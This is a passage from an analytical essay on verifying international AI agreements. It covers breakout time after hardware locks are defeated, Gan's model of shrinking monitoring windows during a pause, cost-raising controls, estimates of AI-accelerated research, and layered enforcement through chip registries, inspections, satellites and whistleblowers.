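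Training while the conversion continues saves as much time as doubling the number of laboratories. The training run needs 300,000 chip-months (100,000 chips for three months). Chips unlocked during the five months of conversion could complete about 250,000 of these, and the full stock would finish the rest in two weeks. In practice the state would probably save less time, because a large run is hard to organise while the number of chips keeps changing.

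After a class break, the other governments would be two months too late, even if the break had taken ten years to find. A state that only wants to run a finished model is even harder to stop, because it might need just 5,000 chips and could unlock them in about a week.

### Strength measured in machine time

The example shows how strong a lock has to be. With an alarm after two months, a three-month response and three months of training, the other governments act in time only if conversion takes at least two months. The lock must therefore keep the state from unlocking more than 50,000 chips a month. Exceeding that rate would require more than 11,000 circuit-editing machines if each chip takes a week, but only a dozen if each chip takes ten minutes.

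By the same calculation, if the other governments could respond in two months instead of three, a lock that delayed the conversion by one month would do as well as the stronger one. Preparing the response in advance may be cheaper than redesigning the chip.

### An agreement whose response window shrinks

The numbers in such an example would change during a long agreement, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how they might do so. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries that agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. When the pause begins, AI systems can already automate machine learning engineering. One country, the follower, is six months behind the leader.

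If the follower secretly resumes, it progresses through its own research and ideas it gets from the leader. These ideas supply 81% of its progress at first and close about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less left to borrow, so the follower needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead.

That figure holds only at the start of the pause. The agreement stops both countries from training better systems but not from installing more chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, so that pace doubles every year. A follower that cheats later is just as far behind but has more chips, so it catches up sooner. If it starts cheating in month 24, it needs only 5.74 months to catch up.

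Monitoring must intensify as this window shrinks. In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that the other does not answer at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as cooperation.

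A 32% chance of detection within 12 months takes little monitoring effort, since inspectors who need 31 months on average to find a violation could provide it. Achieving the same chance within six months takes twice the effort and, in the model, twice the cost. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Is cooperation worth it? |
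|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Both countries could still deter cheating after that date, but they would do better to abandon the agreement and race.

Monitoring that is enough to deter cheating is also far from enough to prevent it. With a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing that to one time in ten at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country would pay.

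### How far to trust month 18.9

The date moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is worth it |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
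| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and relies on its own research | Never |

The latest month the model can give is 31.8, because after that the 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. The baseline optimistically assumes no delay in responding, and each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Gan recalls an American assessment of START, the nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, which distinguished between collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. Governments could do much of the work on the last two before any alarm.

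Gan says that the calibration is illustrative. The values that the two countries put on survival and control are not based on evidence, and several other inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The dates follow from those inputs, and Gan warns against reading them as estimates of how long a real treaty would last.

The model's results are sensitive to the assumed risk of catastrophe. The baseline payoffs assume a much lower risk than the scenario, which puts it at 75% if development runs at full speed. At 75%, the leader would at first rather stay paused than answer a violation with a race that would probably end in disaster. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. At 25%, cooperation is worth so little more than racing that the agreement fails almost at once.

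Gan's idea of a decisive breakout is also debatable. In the model, a follower wins by passing the frozen leader. But in the same scenario, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The follower has little reason to cheat unless a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or a military advantage.

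The direction of the result is more certain than the dates. As long as chips accumulate during a pause, a fixed standard for detecting violations will eventually be too slow. A rule that inspectors must find any violation within a year would suit the first month of Gan's pause. At month 12, inspectors could take ten months to find a violation and still meet the standard, although the cheater needed only 8.61. Nuclear inspectors already vary their standard. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which is much further from being usable in a bomb.

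### What a lock on the chips would change

Gan assumes that a cheater can use all its chips from the first day. If the chips carried a lock, the cheater would have to unlock them first, and inspectors would have that much longer to notice. By Gan's figures, a lock that added two months of detectable work would keep cooperation worthwhile until about month 28 instead of month 18.9.

The lock also restrains the country that has kept the agreement, which may have to unlock its own chips before it can respond. If the lock delayed the cheater by two months and the responder by three, the cheater would gain a month compared with having no lock, and cooperation would be worthwhile only until month 14.8. The agreement therefore needs a quick, lawful way to release the responder's chips once inspectors confirm a violation, and the cheater must not be able to trigger this release with a false accusation.

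A lock that has to be broken separately on each chip could also make Gan's window shrink more slowly. The window shrinks because a cheater can use a growing stock of chips, but a state whose laboratories unlock 20,000 chips a month needs five months to unlock 100,000, whether it owns 100,000 or a million. Owning more chips would not speed up its breakout, although owning better ones would, since each unlocked chip would do more work. A class break, which defeats the lock on every chip of the same design at once, would remove this advantage.

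To keep the time from running out without relying on the mechanism, an agreement has to limit the number of chips. If it only limits how much they may compute, a state that breaks the limit can use every chip it has installed. In Gan's model, computing power grows at a set rate and the countries don't negotiate over it.

Restricting chips may also delay a follower less than keeping ideas from leaking. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time at the start. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach it adds 2.9 months. The two changes aren't equally difficult to make, and the model doesn't include the cost of either.

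### Why a fixed barrier wears down

Breakout time can also shrink when no government cheats and the rules stay the same. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study of keeping dangerous AI capabilities from untrustworthy actors, Sytsma (2026) argues that the cost of reproducing a capability, once someone has demonstrated it, tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, the capability becomes worth acquiring for more actors, and the authorities have to watch more of them, which may eventually take more work than they can sustain.

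A control that raises the cost of reproducing a capability delays a group with a fixed budget until falling prices cancel the increase. Suppose a capability costs $90 million to reproduce, the cost falls to a third each year, and a group would pay up to $10 million. Without a control, the group can afford it after two years. Doubling the cost would delay the group by about seven and a half months, and a two-year delay would require multiplying the cost by nine. In general, if the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, a control that multiplies it by *k* delays the group by ln *k* / ln *r* years. If the cost fell to a tenth each year, doubling it would delay the group by less than four months.

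Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools buy a limited amount of time. Enforcement can extend that time if its costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Timed location checks probably meet this condition, but physical inspections don't.

The most powerful systems, by contrast, have become more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of whether countries can build their own advanced AI, cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times per year since 2020. But any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap to reach, so "a determined state can always build last year's model". A control that only raises costs can therefore keep a rival behind the frontier for as long as the frontier keeps moving, but it can't keep the rival below a fixed level for long.

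A treaty that pauses development sets a fixed limit on computing, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the limit has to come down over time because algorithmic progress lowers the amount of computing needed for a dangerous capability. Better hardware also fits the same computing into smaller facilities, which makes secret ones harder to find.

In the worked example, suppose that after a year of such progress the forbidden system needs only a third as many chips and still takes three months to train. The laboratories would unlock the 33,000 chips in about seven weeks, and the system would be ready less than five months after the first chip was unlocked. Even with the lock and inspections as strong as before, a three-month response to an alarm at two months would now finish slightly too late.

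During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also coordinated limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that the controls delayed adversaries' development but did not prevent them from acquiring the technology.

### What a month is worth when progress speeds up

A month of delay is worth more if a violator could accomplish more in it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best public estimate of how fast progress has become at a leading developer. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data.

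Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

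If AI progresses at twice its old pace, a six-month delay sets a rival back by what used to be a year of progress. At 1.3 times the old pace the setback is about eight months' worth, and at three times it is a year and a half's. The larger setback matters most if the country that imposed the delay keeps developing AI. If everyone has paused, the six months are useful mainly for detecting a violation and responding to it.

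Faster progress also leaves less time for the response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes a feedback loop in which AI automates AI research and quickly produces far more capable systems. It also discusses a world where rival states deter each other from dangerous projects by threatening sabotage. That arrangement is stable only if states can detect and stop a rival's project before it gives the rival a decisive advantage. The same condition applies to an agreement enforced by chips, and the feedback loop makes it harder to meet.

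AI would not speed up every stage of a breakout equally. If it halved the search and the training in the worked example, cutting open chips would still take five months, because that is mostly physical work. Allison and Herzog (2025) make a similar point about nuclear weapons, where AI can shorten the design work but the flow of material sets a hard limit. The finished system would arrive six and a half months after the first unlocked chip instead of eight, and the time to spare would fall from three months to one and a half. After a class break, the whole breakout would take six weeks and end before the two-month alarm.

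Governments would also have trouble responding faster. AI tools could help analysts confirm that inspectors had found a real violation, but a cabinet would still have to decide whether to abandon a treaty. This makes it more useful to agree on procedures in advance, and to use mechanisms that can be broken only by physical work on each chip.

The chips may also become more valuable to a violator. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes separately from its team in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves much more, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. She roughly estimates that researchers are ten times faster, and Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If AI does most of the research, a state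 with locked chips is short of researchers as well as equipment. It might use its first few thousand unlocked chips to run AI researchers instead of waiting until it had enough for a large training run.

Outsiders can't check the main conclusion behind these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public estimate rests on benchmark scores, which according to Bot Mutiny showed a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic but 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. The estimate also describes one company working at full speed, and a secret project on unlocked chips would probably progress more slowly.

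### Whether delay is worth anything unless someone uses it

Critics can object that a delay only postpones the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) helps quantify this by modeling whether developers should publish the weights of their AI systems (the numbers that make up a trained system). In the model, the case for withholding a system weakens as adversaries become able to get the same capability sooner by other means.

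Its formula for discounting future harm gives a sense of scale. If adversaries would get a capability after an average wait of one year, and the harm then continued indefinitely, the delay would avoid only about 9% of the harm at a discount rate of 10% a year. An average wait of two years would avoid about 17%. If defenders used the extra year to halve the damage the capability could do, the remaining harm would be about 42% of the original instead of 83%, so most of the benefit would come from the defenders' work.

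Gan reports a similar contrast. If both countries race, the model's chance of catastrophe is 80%. If only the leading country pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing into safety work, the chance falls to 29%. If it uses the pause to serve more customers instead, the chance is 71%. But these figures assume that all danger ends once one country finishes developing its most powerful system. If the other country's project remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance is above 90% with either pause, and how the leader spends the year makes little difference.

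The objection is therefore right about delay without a plan for using it. It applies less to a response window, which gives a government earlier warning. That warning is useful only if the government can act on it, for example by restarting its own programme or blocking the violator's next shipment of chips.

Time gained by slowing weaker actors has other uses. Sytsma recommends developing defences against the particular harms a capability could cause, by controlling the other things an attacker would need. Making a biological weapon, for example, would take materials and equipment as well as an AI model, and governments may be able to control the materials and equipment long after the model has become cheap. Better-protected chips would also need several years to displace the old ones, and a weak mechanism can cover part of that period, provided somebody is building the new chips.

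### Whether anyone can estimate breakout time in advance

The other objection is that nobody can know the breakout time until someone breaks out. Iran's was easier to estimate because inspectors had counted its centrifuges and weighed its uranium, and the rest could be calculated from the physics of enrichment. Even so, the one-year figure left out the work of turning the uranium into a weapon, which outsiders would have had trouble observing. Estimates could be badly wrong where the facts were hidden. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

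Nobody can reliably estimate how long it would take to find a flaw in an AI chip. The search might take four years, or it might have ended last week. A cautious government would count the search time as zero. This doesn't reduce the warning time in the worked example, because the government gets no warning from a search it can't see.

The conversion rate is more promising, because a hired team can time the work on each chip and intelligence agencies can estimate how many suitable machines a state owns. Even a wide estimate can be useful. If a state could unlock between 10,000 and 50,000 chips a month, the system in the example would be ready five to 13 months after the first unlocked chip. If the alarm came at two months and the response took three, the response would finish just in time in the worst case and eight months early in the best. A government could rely on an agreement that left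 enough time to respond even at the fastest estimated rate, and if the agreement didn't, the government would know how much faster it needed to respond.

Training time is harder to bound because the computing required changes from year to year and developers keep their methods secret. Estimates based on released systems may lag behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from public models alone, one could argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. An inspectorate would need access to data on internal models to avoid relying on outdated training times.

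Inspectors can also work from the total computing a state could hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe data centers that record their chips' work and then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The training run in the example needs about 220 million chip-hours. If a state had a million registered chips and inspectors could not account for 5% of their time, it would have about 36 million unexplained chip-hours a month. If it could combine them, it could complete the run in six months. Cutting the unexplained share to 1% would extend that to two and a half years.

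This would bound the violation without requiring a guess at how long an attack on the chip takes, but it covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart also found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Barnett and Scher list as open questions how long a state would take to make its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability. Until someone answers these questions, any breakout time promised in an AI treaty would be far less certain than the one-year figure for Iran, and the treaty's members would need to revise it every few months.

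## Whether tracking, inspections and intelligence can make up for a weak chip

A government that can't predict how long a chip's protections will last can still make it hard for anyone to attack the chip unnoticed. Layered enforcement combines on-chip mechanisms with chip tracking, inspections, intelligence and penalties, so an attacker who defeats the chip's protections still has to evade the other measures.

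*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes such a system for a treaty whose members all use chips with guarantee processors. A member that secretly wanted several thousand chips not bound by the treaty's limits could try to get them at any point between the factory and the data center.

### From the factory to the data center

The state would try to alter the guarantee processor at the factory, before it is sealed in. To prevent this, the FlexHEG researchers propose locking the manufacturing machines to the agreed design unless the treaty's international body authorises another, recording the work on camera, and having each bloc of countries keep a representative on site. The factory's own staff are another obstacle. A specialist interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that changing an existing chip's design normally takes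 several sign-offs, and that many people in the company would know about it.

There are few factories to watch, since Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen that could make advanced chips in 2023. But in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues reviewed the ways of protecting chip production and found none sufficient alone. They recommend combining them, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage.

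After production, someone other than the manufacturer would test each guarantee processor at a randomly assigned facility. About one in 1,000 finished devices would then go through much longer tests. Engineers would feed them unexpected inputs, check that they disable themselves when tampered with, and sometimes image their circuits in detail.

If testers pick a share *p* of all devices at random and *n* devices are compromised, the chance that they pick at least one compromised device, and so expose the state, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-1,000 sample and 1,000 compromised devices, that chance is about 63%. (The paper's footnote gives the right figure but mislabels the formula as the chance that none is sampled.) The chance rises to 95% with 3,000 compromised devices and falls to about 10% with 100.

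The devices would travel in tamper-evident packaging, and a registry would record who owns each one. Each customer would receive a random mix, so the state couldn't buy the batch it had compromised. If it buys a tenth of all devices and wants 1,000 compromised ones, it has to compromise about 10,000 at the factory. Inspecting one device in every 1,000 would then almost certainly catch at least one of them.

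Once the chips are installed, inspectors would visit a random sample of them, check that the registered owner still has them and look for signs of tampering. Broken devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so that an owner couldn't keep working chips by declaring them broken. Scher and Thiergart also propose that both sides watch the gates through which equipment enters and leaves, a method that START inspectors used at missile factories.

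Meters outside the chips can record how much electricity a cluster uses, and taps on the cables can copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. If the owner declares light work but the meters show the power draw of a large training run, inspectors have reason to ask questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector review the code once while measuring the power draw, to get a known pattern to compare with later readings.

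They also propose dividing a data center into groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and links between groups that are fast enough for answering users' text questions but too slow for training a large model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study, helps show how slow those links would have to be. It models a developer who trains across many small sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100s. Over ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need about $31 million of hardware and up to two years. At 10 megabits, it would need about $2.8 billion of hardware. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest published run of this kind used only a twentieth as much computation.

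Rahman also found that monitoring internet traffic would probably not expose such a developer. Each site would send less than 40 megabits per second, and the developer could disguise the traffic as almost anything.

Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find chips that never reached a monitored building. The FlexHEG researchers expect agencies to watch for front companies, unexplained buildings in satellite images, and AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that financial records could reveal chip rentals or hiring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips.

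Satellites find large data centers much more easily than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other air-conditioned container. A state can also hide a larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could build one for 100,000 H100s under the sea, although disguising a site as an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

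### What inspectors can find on installed chips

The sampling rule also works for installed chips if it accounts for tampering that inspectors miss. Engineers can take a device apart at the factory, but an inspector in a working data center may only be able to look at the seals and the casing, and could miss careful tampering. If an inspector recognises a tampered chip with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ.

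Suppose a state has 100,000 registered chips, and inspectors examine a new random sample of one in 1,000 each month.

| Tampered chips | How often an inspector recognises one | Chance of discovery in one month | Chance of discovery in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Always | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | One time in ten | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Always | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | One time in ten | 10% | 70% |
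| 50 | Always | 5% | 45% |
| Any number | Never | 0% | 0% |

A hundred inspections a month are plenty to catch a state that cuts open thousands of chips for a large training run, provided the cutting leaves marks, but they are a poor defence against a state that needs only 50 chips. The yearly figures also assume that the tampered chips stay in place all year. A state that finishes training in three months faces only three monthly rounds of inspections.

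The last row of the table shows the most serious limit. An attack through a firmware flaw may leave no physical trace, so inspectors could examine every chip in the building and find nothing. Inspections can therefore make up for a weak enclosure but not for a class break in software. Detecting a class break requires evidence from outside the chip, such as a power reading that doesn't match the declared work or a report from someone who knows about the attack.

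### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and recommends a short calculation. Suppose three layers would catch a particular violation 40%, 30% and 50% of the time. If they work independently, the violation escapes all three with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%, so together they catch it 79% of the time.

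Now suppose that the layers with the 40% and 30% chances are random inspections and location checks, and that both work from the same registry. If a bribed official deletes the diverted chips from the registry, inspectors never visit those chips and no server checks for their replies, so both layers fail. Only the third layer is left, and the chance of detection falls to 50%.

Adding more layers wouldn't remove a weakness they all share. Ten independent layers that each caught 30% of violations would together catch 97%. But if all ten relied on one registry, and a violator had a one-in-five chance of controlling it and so evading every layer, they would catch about 78%. A hundred such layers couldn't exceed 80%. Two independent layers that each caught 60% would do better, at 84%.

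Engineers who protect dangerous machinery call this problem common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) lists it as one reason CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, can't judge safety by checking a few separate limits. ATLAS, one of CERN's large detectors, has a safety system that can shut down equipment without going through the normal controls.

The layers around an AI chip share several weaknesses:

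| What the violator controls | Layers that fail together | What could still expose the violation |
|---|---|---|
| The chip registry | Random inspections, location checks, counts of missing chips | Satellite images, whistleblowers, foreign intelligence |
| The key that signs the chips' firmware | Computation totals, location replies, remote attestation | Outside power meters, cameras, whistleblowers |
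| The official who plans inspections | Inspections, reviews of camera footage | Chip reports that go to a different body, foreign intelligence |
| A small and loyal staff | Whistleblowers, interviews | Chip reports, power meters, random inspections |

A state that cheats may not have to bribe officials, because it appoints them. For this reason, the FlexHEG researchers want representatives of rival blocs in the factory, and Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral outside verifiers. The FlexHEG scheme also uses random draws to assign devices to testing facilities, to choose the one in 1,000 that gets longer tests, and to distribute devices to customers. If a single office made all three draws, corrupting it would still defeat all three safeguards.

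Layers can also strengthen each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ones: the chip's own security features, network taps, outside sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three can expose attacks on the first three, because breaking chips takes people and any of them might talk. By the same sampling rule, if each person who knows about a secret programme has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200.

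AI could reduce the number of people a secret project needs. The technical report on OpenAI's GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and the report on Google's Gemini credits 1,254. If AI systems did most of that work, a state could run a secret project with a small, carefully chosen staff, which would make whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence less effective. The study suggests requiring AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but acknowledges that the violator could remove that behaviour. Someone would still have to remove it, and that person might disclose the violation.

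### Shavit's scheme and what later work changed

Shavit (2023) proposed an early design for combining chips and inspectors in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). Firmware would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy the part of the AI model in its memory, and the chip would store a digital fingerprint of the copy. The chip's owner would have to keep records of every training run, including the data and settings, so that a verifier could check whether the declared run would have produced that fingerprint.

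Shavit expected that a state with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its protections, so he relied on inspectors to notice. They would examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location, checking each chip's serial number, collecting the fingerprints and looking for physical tampering.

The inspections would need only a few hundred inspectors. Shavit imagined 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations. Completing that run in a month would take about 1,300 chips, or one in 7,800. To have a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI has since counted, and the same assumptions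 about speed, the job would take about 470 inspectors.

Later researchers trusted the chip less. Shavit cited NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a similar use of firmware, although NiceHash had fully unlocked most of the affected cards the year before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that much of the verification be done by separate devices, which engineers can design for security and attach to existing chips. Checking the owner's training records has also proved difficult. Scher and Thiergart note that rerunning part of a training run requires a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets.

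Shavit's decision to count chips rather than buildings has held up better. The developer in Rahman's model can hide from satellites by using 34 small sites, but this takes about 540 powerful chips, more than a single large site would need. A registry that covers most chips makes hiding this way harder.

The weak point is unregistered chips, which random inspections can't find because inspectors can only sample registered ones. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might never find, and the number has grown since. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

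### Layers that stop at the border

Chatham House's April 2026 commentary applies the idea of layers to AI policy as a whole. It argues that any single point of control, including export controls on chips, "will be circumvented". It recommends combining limits on the computing power available for training powerful AI, restrictions on who can run finished models and for what purposes, and identity checks on customers who use advanced systems through the cloud. It argues that evading all three at once would be much harder than evading one or two.

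That is true only for someone who has to evade all three. A company that trains a model on smuggled chips in its own building never goes through the cloud provider's identity check. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips avoids both that check and the restrictions on running models. In the calculation above, a layer the violator never encounters has a 0% chance of catching them.

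The commentary also argues that allies must share the controls, because if each country builds its own, evaders will use the gaps between them. Suppose one country has the three layers that together catch 79% of violations, while its neighbour has a single layer that catches 30%. A smuggler who can choose will go through the neighbour, and the first country's extra layers will hardly matter. The commentary expresses doubt that allies can rely on Washington, which scrapped one set of export rules in May 2025 and has since relaxed its controls on some advanced chips, including the H200.

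A single registry for all the allies would close the gaps between them, but one corrupt official could then hide chips from every country at once. Allies could reduce that risk by agreeing on common rules while each keeps its own copy of the records, so that comparing the copies would reveal a deletion in one of them.

### What only the chip can report

If inspections, cameras and power meters are good enough, the on-chip mechanism may be unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that don't exist yet. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, every chip is in a monitored building. If the other checks fail, inspectors can still have the building's power cut off. Off-chip measures also cover the millions of chips already in use, which new on-chip mechanisms can't.

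Measures outside the chip give only indirect evidence of what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* presents this as the main argument for the chip's own features, which can record the code and data directly, while every other layer works "from the outside". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that power and network monitors can't show what is happening inside a computation.

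The difference matters more as AI training becomes more efficient. Suppose again that a forbidden system needs 100,000 chips for three months. If outside measures could not account for 2% of the work done by a million chips, a state could use that 2% to train the system in 15 months, or in five if better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that on-chip mechanisms don't depend on how many auditors are available, which will matter more as the number of AI systems grows. But the experts it cites disagree widely about whether states could rely on such mechanisms to check each other. The most optimistic thought reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

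A whistleblower's report or a count of the chips in a room doesn't depend on anything inside the chip, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes too far when it claims that without hardware-level verification, the other layers rest on an "unverifiable foundation". It is also unrealistic at present to expect a good enough chip to need no outside help. The FlexHEG researchers say that doing without a registry would require perfectly tamper-proof devices, rules that could block every violation, and no danger from chips outside the system. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when governments first rely on the chips.

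How secure a chip must be therefore depends on whether inspectors can reach it. Guards and meters can make up for much of the weakness in a treaty partner's registered chips, but once someone has smuggled a chip out of their reach, only a mechanism inside it can still limit its use.
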